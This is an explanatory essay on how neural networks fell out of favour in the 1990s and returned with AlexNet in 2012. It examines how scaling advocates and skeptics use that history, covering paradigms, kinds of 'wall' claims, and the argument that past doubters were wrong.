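# The neural network revival as an analogy in debates over the limits of deep learning

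## How neural networks fell out of favour and came back, 1995 to 2012

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has been the dominant approach to artificial intelligence since the 2010s. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, are neural networks of this sort. But from the mid-1990s most machine learning researchers favoured other methods, and they returned to neural networks in large numbers only after one won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

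Both sides in the dispute over the limits of deep learning cite this episode. Advocates of scaling want to improve AI mainly by using more computation, more data and larger models, with largely the same method. They argue that experts once wrongly wrote off neural networks, so today's predictions of a limit deserve little weight. Skeptics argue that the leading methods of the 2000s also looked secure before a rival displaced them. The strength of each argument depends partly on what happened between 1995 and 2012, and the usual account of those years is too simple in several places.

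### The methods in question

A single unit in a neural network does very little. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f whose graph is not a straight line. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

and this output becomes an input to units in the next layer. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and gives out ten scores, one per digit. The weights start out random and the scores worthless. Training means running labelled examples through the network, measuring the error with a "loss function" E, and changing every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces E.

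That direction is hard to find for a weight in the middle of the network, because the weight affects the output through many other units. Backpropagation finds it with the chain rule of calculus. The program first computes how E would change with the input to each unit in the last layer, which is called the unit's error signal. It then works backwards through the connections to compute the error signals in each earlier layer in turn. For a connection from unit j to unit k, the derivative of E with respect to the weight is the output of j multiplied by the error signal at k. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three leading figures in the revival, describe backpropagation as simply a practical use of the chain rule, and say that several groups discovered the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

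A support vector machine (SVM), a method that dates from 1992, also learns from labelled examples. Given two classes of points, it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In the simplest case it finds the weights w and offset b that minimize ‖w‖² while every training example xᵢ, with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, lets the same calculation draw curved boundaries. The method was mathematically attractive because this problem is convex. Its loss is shaped like a single bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill ends at the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a program going downhill may stop at the bottom of a high one, called a "local minimum".

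### An earlier and different dispute

Neural networks had already gone out of fashion once, and accounts of their history often conflate the two declines. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an image recognition machine with a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The standard example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single layer cannot compute this function, and in the popular story the proof ended research in the field.

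The story does not hold up well. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, points out that researchers had known since 1943 that networks with more layers can compute any such function, and that Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis was full of examples. They lacked a good way to train more than one layer. Nils Nilsson, who worked on neural networks in the 1960s, gave the same explanation in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. Meanwhile, funding and researchers moved to symbolic AI, which tried to program intelligence as explicit rules and logic.

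By the 1990s the situation differed on both counts. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made backpropagation widely known, so researchers had a training method. Unlike symbolic AI, the SVM learned from data, as neural networks did. One objection links the two periods. Liu recounts that Hinton resisted trying backpropagation for several years in the early 1980s, partly because he expected it to get stuck in local minima.

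### Why researchers turned away

Neural networks did well at first on small images. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun trained one to read handwritten zip codes from a set of 9,298 digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his technology to process checks. Networks did badly on larger, more complex images. The journalist Timothy Lee took an AI course at Princeton in 2008. He recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that the lecture and the textbook left him thinking neural networks had become a "backwater".

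Researchers doubted neural networks for three main reasons. Deep networks were hard to train, and in *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a computer vision researcher says that only five laboratories in the world knew how to do it. Training was not guaranteed to find the best solution, because the loss function was not convex. Support vector machines also often gave better results on the small datasets of the time.

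These objections had some basis. Hinton later said, in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that rival methods in the 1990s "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems" and were easier for a novice to apply. The worry about local minima had weaker support. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that local minima did not seem to cause trouble in practice, but they called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery", which was little help to a reviewer who wanted a proof.

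### Measuring the consensus

Most evidence for the low standing of neural networks comes from the memories of people who were there, and the best-known accounts are from researchers whose approach eventually prevailed. Two sources come closer to measuring that standing.

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft Research, reports a remark made in 2000 by the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), a leading machine learning meeting. The organizers said that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated with rejection, while support vector machines (SVMs) and two families of probabilistic techniques, Bayesian networks and variational methods, correlated with acceptance. The remark is second-hand and gives no figures. The correlation also does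 not show that reviewers marked papers down for their topic, since stronger researchers may already have moved to other subjects.

Nor was the door shut. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* lists 152 papers from that year's meeting, among them "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" by Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent, an early relative of today's LLMs. (Its title, as it happens, avoids the phrase "neural networks".)

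In the rest of the 2003 paper, a neural network beat the SVMs. Simard and colleagues tested a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small visual features at every position in an image, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They enlarged the training set with artificially distorted copies of the digits. With simple distortions such as shifts and rotations, the network misclassified 0.6% of the test images, the same as the best SVM in their comparison. With a new kind of rubbery, "elastic" distortion, its error fell to 0.4%. The SVM was not trained on elastic distortions, so the comparison was not quite even, and the gap was about twenty test images. Still, this was the best MNIST result that Simard and colleagues knew of, and they blamed the slowdown in neural network research on a perception that training required "arcane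 black magic".

The other measurement comes from Cardon and colleagues, who searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, and collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI. They compared how many from each group other scientists cited in each period. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

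That is the opposite of what the usual story suggests, because the chart compares neural networks with symbolic AI. The search terms for the opposing camp were phrases such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" (a logic programming language), and did not include support vector machines (SVMs) or kernels. The chart therefore records the decline of symbolic AI and has no bearing on whether SVMs displaced neural networks. The search also covered the whole database, so an engineer who used a small network to forecast river levels would count as much as a machine learning theorist. It is a misreading to cite the chart as proof that science at large abandoned neural networks in the 1990s.

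Cardon and colleagues base their account of the marginalization on other historical sources and three anonymous interviews with French computer scientists. They date the worst years from 1995 to 2007, when institutional support was scarce and conferences rejected neural network papers. One interviewee remembered that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun, then a visiting professor. Another recalled that supporters of SVMs answered every submission with the complaint that networks were not convex. When NIPS rejected their papers in 2007, the neural network researchers held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and took participants there by road. LeCun's talk was titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

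### How far the marginalization went

The testimony agrees on the fields in which neural networks lost favour. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues wrote that in the late 1990s the machine learning community had "largely forsaken" neural networks, and that researchers in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. This loss of standing mattered a great deal because the leading conferences in these fields shaped careers and determined what graduate students learned.

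Neural networks remained in commercial use and under study while they were out of favour. The check reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 was used commercially at several American banks and processed millions of checks. At one point it read more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. A large share of commercial software for reading printed and handwritten text used some kind of multilayer network. Specialist journals such as *Neural Networks* and *Neural Computation* continued to publish throughout the period, and the field kept its own conferences.

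The recovery was also gradual, and it began years before 2012. Around 2006 a small group supported by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a new way to prepare deep networks for training. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. This gave the network sensible starting weights, which backpropagation then fine-tuned. In 2009 researchers applied the technique to speech using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for video games that made training ten or twenty times faster. Their system broke the record on a standard speech recognition test, and by 2012 Android phones were using systems developed from it.

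In computer vision, convolutional networks trained on GPUs had already won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, with half the error rate of humans and a third of that of the nearest competing program. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory built the winning system, cites the result in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* to dispute the claim that the mainstream had forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. He and the people he criticizes all have a stake in the dispute, but the result is a fair objection to any account in which nothing happened before ImageNet. The year 2012 is best seen as the point when the rest of the field could no longer ignore neural networks.

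### The ImageNet result

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started work on the ImageNet dataset in 2007, and her team paid online workers to check and label 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could make use of so many images. To attract interest, Li turned part of the data into an annual contest with 1,000 categories. Entries that used SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first.

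In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error rate of 15.3% for their entry and 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained on 1.2 million images with two Nvidia GTX 580s, which were graphics cards made for video games, and training one network took less than a week.

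The design came from the same family as LeNet-5, the digit-reading network that LeCun and his co-authors had described in 1998.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with adjustable weights | 7 | 8 |
| Adjustable weights | about 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |

AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many weights. It also differed in technique, for example by using a simpler unit function, f(z) = max(0, z), that speeds up the training of deep networks. But one researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence that October, Li asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones LeCun had invented in the 1980s. LeCun reportedly answered that they were exactly the same.

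The same researcher recalled that the vision specialists were dismayed. For years they had designed by hand the features that a program would extract from an image and pass to an SVM or similar classifier. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels, so its win was a defeat for their whole way of working as well as for one classifier. Their approach had assumed that people needed to understand each step to build a good system.

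Lee notes in Understanding AI that the result can support two different lessons. One is that scale matters, because a method from the 1980s and 1990s succeeded once it had enough data and computing power. The other is that conventional wisdom can be wrong, because most experts had backed other methods. A researcher who followed either lesson in 2012 would have worked on large neural networks, but the two lessons conflict now that most experts back those networks.

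## What counts as a paradigm, a wall and a displacement

A skeptic who says that AI needs a new paradigm may mean a new kind of neural network, or a system with no neural network at all. These are very different forecasts, and the events of 2012 do not support them equally. People use "wall" and "displacement" just as loosely. Some disputes about the future of deep learning shrink once both sides define these terms.

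### Paradigms at several levels

"Paradigm" in this sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, which gives them puzzles and the tools to solve them. If researchers repeatedly fail to solve important puzzles, they may lose confidence in the paradigm and adopt a rival, a change Kuhn called a revolution. In a 1969 postscript, he distinguished two meanings of the word. A paradigm can be everything that a scientific community shares, including its beliefs, values and techniques. It can also be a particular solved problem that the community uses as a model for later work, as computer vision researchers used AlexNet after 2012.

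In the postscript, Kuhn also wrote that a paradigm governs "not a subject matter but rather a group of practitioners", and that a revolution may take place in a community of fewer than twenty-five people. By this standard, the change in 2012 was a revolution for computer vision researchers, who gave up their hand-designed features, but hardly one for the few laboratories that had trained convolutional networks all along.

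Writers on the history of AI disagree about where one paradigm ends and the next begins. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning, so the move from SVMs to deep networks counts as a paradigm change. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, places the shift at the rise of data-driven machine learning, which includes both SVMs and neural networks. The move to deep networks in 2012 would then be a change within one paradigm. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* adds a "general intelligence" paradigm after deep learning, starting with pre-trained models such as GPT. By that division, the deep learning paradigm has already been replaced, although the systems that replaced it are still made of deep networks.

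The blogger Scott Alexander avoids having to choose one level. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, he lists the main discoveries on the road to today's LLMs:

- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer and the LLM (2017)
- chatbots trained with human feedback (2022)
- models that reason step by step before they answer (2024)

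A transformer is a network design that lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others. Alexander compares the list to an evolutionary tree. All of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and a digit reader from the 1990s share only a distant one. He then asks which ancestor today's LLMs would share with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever the human mind can. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. (He uses the list mainly to estimate how soon the next discovery of each size might arrive.)

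Whether "the paradigm will be replaced" is true therefore depends on the level, as some possible successors show.

| Possible successor to today's LLMs | Broadest thing it would replace | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A better architecture for predicting text | Transformers | LLMs, deep learning, neural networks |
| Deep networks that learn mainly from video | LLMs | Deep learning, neural networks |
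| Brain-like networks that learn without backpropagation | Deep learning, if its definition includes backpropagation | Neural networks |
| Explicit rules and logic alone | Neural networks | None of these |

LLMs are neural networks, so a successor with no neural network in it would also have no LLM in it. Neural networks are therefore no more likely to lose their place than LLMs are. Evidence that AI researchers often change architectures is relevant to the top row of the table but has little bearing on the bottom row.

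### Trying to word a bet

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (June 2022), Alexander tried to turn his disagreement with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, into predictions. He predicted that AGI would be "a descendant in some important way" of the deep learning that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He also predicted that, before 2030, a "deep-learning-based language model" would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

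In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that these terms ruled out almost nothing. A system with a dozen mechanisms, only one of them a deep network, might still pass as "deep learning based". As for "descendant", Marcus imagined an AGI that was half LLM and half Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements. Supporters of LLMs would be tempted to declare victory, while Marcus would claim a moral victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, so nobody could settle a bet on those terms.

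Alexander also predicted that AGI would involve no further paradigm shifts, meaning that its "brain" would not differ from the AIs of 2022 much more than those differed from the AIs of 2015. The transformer appeared between those dates, in 2017, so by his 2022 standard a change that large would arguably not have counted as a paradigm shift. In his 2026 essay, however, Alexander treats the transformer as a paradigm in its own right.

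Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a language-processing researcher at Edinburgh, tried a more operational definition in the same year. He wrote a short description of the methods then in use, and Marcus proposed to count anything outside it as a paradigm shift. Under this rule, nobody has to judge whether a new method descends from an older one. Marcus gave the example of a field that moves from simply enlarging LLMs to using them as one component of a larger architecture, with a memory that stores symbolic statements.

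The weakness of this definition is that it may be very easy to meet. One reader asked under Marcus's post whether Memorizing Transformers, a design that gives a transformer an external memory, was already a paradigm shift. If it was, paradigm shifts are very common, and a forecast that one is coming is nearly certain to come true. Alexander's wording made his forecast hard to get wrong, and a strict reading of this definition would do the same for Marcus's.

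### Four kinds of wall

A wall claim is a claim that an approach will stop improving, or will never do some stated thing, for a stated reason. The reason may be that the approach is incapable in principle, needs resources that nobody has, has diminishing returns, or will run out of an input. The reason determines what evidence would refute the claim.

Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer perceptrons was a claim of impossibility in principle. Researchers can answer such a claim either by building a system of the kind in question that does the supposedly impossible thing, or by showing that the proof covers fewer systems than people think. The second happened here. The proof remains correct, but as Papert stressed in a later essay, *One AI or Many?*, it covered only one class of network.

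Philosophers made broader claims of this sort. In 2002 Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist models (neural networks) could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) considers this no longer plausible, given what deep learning systems can do.

Some such claims concern explanation, however, so good performance does not refute them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. A network that handles both sentences does not refute their argument, since they could reply that it does so only because of its training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends their argument in the age of LLMs.

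Claims about resources are easier to refute, but they may have been true when people made them. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), mainstream researchers widely regarded deep networks as computationally impractical until GPUs solved the problem. Someone who said in 1998 that no university laboratory could train a network of AlexNet's size on a million images was probably right. Such a claim needs a date, because cheaper computation or a more efficient method can make it false. People can also easily mistake it for a claim of impossibility. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that once computing was no longer scarce, neural networks overcame in practice many of their supposed theoretical limits.

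To claim that returns are diminishing, a critic has to say what the returns are. Researchers often find that the loss L of a language model, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with the amount of computation C roughly as

L = aC^(−α)

where a and α are positive constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Returns diminish from the very start under this formula, and yet the loss never stops falling. A wall claim therefore has to add something, for example that the loss will stop following the curve, or that a lower loss will stop bringing some particular ability.

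In 2022 Marcus made a claim about abilities, citing BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models on which some measures improved with scale and others did not. He wrote that the "wall" was whatever was not scaling. He would be refuted if the measures that had not improved later rose with scale alone, but not if they rose because of a new technique. Marcus promised to admit his error on video if a future GPT-10 could follow whole novels and films, provided that it was just a bigger GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles". An LLM that passes the test after extensive reinforcement learning does not meet that condition.

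The input most likely to run out is text written by people. In *Will scaling work*, an essay written as a dialogue, the skeptic argues that there is no way around this shortage unless models can learn from self-play or synthetic data, which models generate themselves. The skeptic thinks a new architecture is unlikely to help, because it would have to improve the use of data by more than transformers improved on LSTMs, a type of network from the 1990s. Either a working substitute for human text or a gain in data efficiency that large would refute the claim. Finding more human text would only postpone the shortage.

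The best-known complaint about neural networks in the 2000s was that they were not convex, which does not fit any of these four kinds well. Reviewers who made it were pointing out that no one had proved the method would work, which is much weaker than giving a reason to think it would fail. The failure of that objection counts against present-day wall claims only if they also lack such a reason.

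### Displacement and absorption

Kuhn wrote mostly about rival theories. A chemist had to choose between phlogiston and oxygen to explain burning, but an engineer can put a petrol engine and an electric motor in the same car. When a dominant approach in AI is no longer sufficient by itself, it can be displaced, meaning that the new leading systems do not contain it as a main part, or absorbed, meaning that it survives as a main part of a larger system.

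A displaced paradigm can remain in use. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* notes that an old paradigm may coexist with its successor, as Newtonian physics does, and SVMs still have users. A successor that keeps the old paradigm's abilities has not necessarily absorbed the old paradigm. Kuhn held that a new paradigm must retain much of the old one's problem-solving power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. A successor to LLMs would therefore have to write good code whether or not it contained an LLM.

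"Main part" is still vague. A rough test is to remove each component in turn and consider what the rest of the system could do.

**Transformers and recurrent networks.** A recurrent network, of which the LSTM is the best-known example, processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Transformers replaced recurrent networks in most language systems after 2017. This displaced an architecture but not deep learning itself, because transformers also have many layers and learn by backpropagation. The change began as absorption in 2014, when researchers added attention, a mechanism that picks out the relevant words of the input, to recurrent networks for translation. Three years later, the transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence, so an addition to the dominant approach became its replacement.

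**Reinforcement learning and LLMs.** In reinforcement learning, an LLM makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. A model trained only on text could still write fluently, but it would reason less well. Reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to build on without that earlier training. Combining the two is a case of absorption, and the methods themselves overlap. Rothschild points out that reinforcement learning systems for games such as chess contain ordinary supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as the correct answers.

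The term "LLM" has broadened. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but people now also use the term for systems that have had a great deal of further training. A skeptic can fairly argue that pure text predictors no longer lead the field, and that keeping the same name obscures this.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof against explicit rules, and LLMs wrote some of the notable proofs of 2026 in it. The checker is symbolic AI in the old sense. An LLM could still propose proofs without Lean, though mathematicians would have to check them by hand, whereas Lean would have nothing to check without the LLM. Discovery therefore depends mainly on the LLM, and certainty mainly on Lean. The test of removing each part may also undervalue Lean, because if developers reward a model during training for proofs that pass the checker, some of the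 checker's contribution stays in the model's weights after they remove it. Marcus could reasonably count such a system in favour of hybrids, but it is not a case of displacement.

**LeCun's world models.** A world model is a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop, including the effects of possible actions. LeCun wants such models to make their predictions in an abstract internal code instead of in words. If they succeeded, they would displace LLMs but not deep learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer on alternatives of this kind, describes deep learning as "perceptrons all the way down", which would still be true. Alexander lists the transformer and the LLM as a single discovery, but LeCun and his colleagues have built some of their world models out of transformers, so transformers could remain in use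 even if LLMs were displaced.

Marcus has long described something closer to absorption. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. So neither of these two well-known skeptics predicts that neural networks will drop out of the leading systems altogether, as SVMs did in computer vision. Anyone who cites 2012 in support of their views is using a case of displacement to argue for a milder change, at least for neural networks.

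### Whether the same approach came back

The argument that experts wrongly dismissed neural networks assumes that the approach that succeeded in 2012 was the one they had dismissed. AlexNet's resemblance to LeNet-5 is good evidence that it was. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* describes modern deep networks as bringing the connectionist programme "to fruition".

But most of the connectionism of the 1980s did not come back. Researchers of that period studied many kinds of network and many learning rules, few of which work well at large scale. The parts that lasted were networks with many layers of nonlinear units, backpropagation, and the practice of training on natural data with little hand-design. Convolutional networks also lasted, as did LSTMs for a time. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, never caught up. Even Rothschild, who thinks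 deep learning vindicates gradual learning from errors, stresses that its success also depended on structures such as the transformer's attention, which go well beyond the older theories.

The aims also changed in one part of the field. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, divide the tradition at about 2010. Classical connectionists built networks to explore what a theory of the mind implied, and they did not take a good fit to the data as proof that a model was the true explanation. Modern connectionists aim for prediction itself. This division concerns networks as scientific models of the brain and behaviour, so it matters little for engineers, who wanted accurate predictions in both periods. It matters more for critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, who rejected connectionism as a theory of human thought. A network that recognizes photographs or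 writes software does not by itself show that people think in the same way.

The answer therefore depends on who dismissed neural networks. The reviewers who turned down papers on convolutional networks in the 2000s rejected essentially the method that won in 2012, although it needed far more data and computing power than most of those papers had used. One branch of connectionism came back but most others stayed out of favour, so a researcher who backed every neglected kind of neural network in 2000 would have been wrong about most of them.

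## The argument that past doubters were wrong, so present ones probably are

Advocates of scaling usually draw a lesson from history about doubters, rather than about neglected ideas in general. They argue that because experts once misjudged neural networks, experts' current warnings that deep learning is about to reach its limits deserve little weight. This argument is common in essays and interviews by people who build or follow large models, but most of them take their examples of mistaken doubt from the years after 2012, when the field had already returned to neural networks.

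### Who makes the argument, and from which years

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument most bluntly in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that skeptics had said year after year that deep learning would never do some particular thing, and had quickly been proved wrong. His lesson from "the past decade of AI" was that "you should never bet against deep learning".

Aschenbrenner's cases are more recent. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, known for never having lost a public bet, wagered that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-3.5 had just got a D, and GPT-4 got an A two months later. Aschenbrenner also lists LeCun, who said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions, and Marcus, who pointed out failings of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that each model's successor overcame.

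Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tells a similar story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024. When he joined the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition, he recalls, everyone was saying that the field lacked the algorithms it needed. He made the networks bigger, gave them more data and found that they improved. Other objections followed: that models could learn grammar but not meaning, that they could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph, that they could not reason, and that data would run out. At first Amodei assumed that the experts were right. By 2024 he had "seen the movie enough times" to expect scaling to continue.

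Amodei made the point again in early 2026. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that the public decides every few months that AI is "hitting a wall", while there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from that February, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether AI might still lack some important ability. Amodei pointed to a history of supposed barriers "dissolving within the big blob of compute".

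Two other advocates draw on the period before 2012. The pseudonymous essayist Branwen (2020) wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* just after OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights. He said that in 2010 only a few "diehard connectionists", whom the rest of the field dismissed as fanatics, would have predicted such a thing. He also attacked the eminent researchers who argued in 2014, 2015 and 2016 that brute force could not work, few of whom ever admitted their mistake.

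The other is Hinton, who lived through the years when neural networks were dismissed, although some of his stories are about the earlier decline. In the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalls that his doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh gave up on neural networks and turned to symbolic AI around the time Hinton arrived.

### The argument in five steps

None of these people sets the argument out formally. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

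1. Qualified experts judged that neural networks could not do the job.
2. They were wrong.
3. They were wrong for a reason that tends to recur, such as underrating scale.
4. Present wall claims come from the same source.
5. Present wall claims therefore deserve little weight.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei can make the argument without the 1990s by using later doubters in the first two premises. In either version, the third and fourth premises have to connect past doubters to present ones. If a thermometer read low last winter and someone has since repaired it, last winter's errors are no reason to add a few degrees to today's reading.

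### What the doubters got wrong

The first premise is true as a description of opinion. Branwen quotes Sutskever's recollection that people in machine learning "didn't believe large neural networks could be trained". It is less clear how many experts predicted failure. A reviewer who rejected a paper because its loss function was not convex was judging that paper, and a researcher who chose an SVM in 2003 was choosing what worked in 2003. Neither needed an opinion about how well neural networks would work in 2012. Branwen complains that respectable critics never give numerical predictions that events could refute. The complaint is fair, but without such predictions nobody can count how often the critics of the 1990s were wrong. An advocate can answer that a field's choices amount to a forecast, because very few laboratories taught students to train deep networks, which made sense only if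 the others expected little from them.

Whether the doubters were wrong depends on when they doubted. Hinton has conceded that rival methods often did as well in the 1990s, and nobody then had the data that AlexNet needed. In a panel discussion transcribed by The Singju Post, he describes a tiny language model from late 1984 that worked on the same basic principles as today's. Progress took forty years, he says, because researchers lacked the computing power and data and did not realize it at the time. If the method's leading advocate could not tell why it was falling short, it is hard to put all the blame on its critics for not seeing that scale would help.

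Some doubters understood the importance of scale. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints Minsky's recollection that he once hoped a big enough network "might get lucky" and learn to picture things. He gave up on the idea after the 1950s because he could not afford a few million neurons, which was a sound judgment at the time.

Branwen quotes a similar story about the physicist Niels Bohr. In 1939 Bohr said that nobody could separate the uranium for an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he came to Los Alamos years later, he told Edward Teller that he had been right, because the Americans had done just that. Like Minsky, Bohr was right about what the project would take, and if he made a mistake, it was doubting that anyone would do it.

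Advocates can reply that it was possible to foresee when the computing power would arrive, because the roboticist Hans Moravec did. In 1998 he estimated that computers costing about $1,000 would reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and rival a human in the 2020s. He blamed slow hardware for AI's lack of progress in thirty of its first fifty years. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. An expert who had read Moravec therefore had grounds to say "not yet" instead of "no". But Branwen's view that this was easy to predict for anyone who listened to "the right people" relies a good deal on hindsight. His list of people who saw this coming in 2010 includes Amodei, who says he entered the field in late 2014.

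### Whether the mistake is one that recurs

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known reason to think that experts keep making the same mistake. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He says that building in knowledge always helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off, and eventually someone breaks through by scaling up search or learning instead.

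The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat systems built on hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later took the trend further.

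Sutton traces the mistake partly to the length of research projects. Computing power grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project, so researchers who plan one project at a time treat it as fixed. This would be a general bias against scale, and the events of 2012 would not have removed it.

Sutton does not discuss the rejection of neural networks in the 1990s, and his account fits only part of it. It fits computer vision, where AlexNet beat features that people had designed by hand, but it fits the preference for SVMs less well, because an SVM is also a general method that learns from data. An advocate could point out that SVMs with kernels made poor use of more data. In its plain form, the method compares every pair of training examples, which is about 720 billion pairs for 1.2 million images. But reviewers favoured SVMs for their mathematical guarantees and their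 results on small datasets, and neither reason involves a wish to build in human knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) disagreed with Sutton's whole account six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning had only moved the human ingenuity elsewhere. Convolutional networks work well because people designed them to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and put their knowledge into the labels of huge training sets.

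A network may never learn what its designers leave out. Brooks mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, he wrote, because people know stop signs are red. He also thought the approach was becoming unaffordable. Only very large companies could pay to train many of the networks, and some computer architects were reporting that the time for a chip's computing power to double was lengthening from one year to twenty.

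Advocates can answer much of this. Branwen cites image models built from transformers, which do not use convolution, as evidence that simple, uniform designs can compete with the most complex ones once they are large enough. On cost, Brooks was right about who could pay, but the companies kept paying. Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that leading developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion per model. But the transformer was itself a new design, and if neural networks succeeded partly because of better designs, scale was only part of what the doubters underrated.

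The distinction matters because a specific error is little reason to distrust an expert about something else. Researchers who worried about local minima were wrong about loss functions, but someone who has corrected that belief may still be right that training text will run out. A general bias would affect their judgment on other questions too. Branwen describes one when he says how easy it was to look at the flaws of existing systems and "imagine that they would never go away".

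If experts have such a bias, they should err in the same direction on unrelated questions, and there is some evidence that they do. The objections Amodei lists concern grammar, paragraphs and reasoning, which have little in common, and models overcame all of them. But he chose these examples to illustrate the point, so they are not a random sample.

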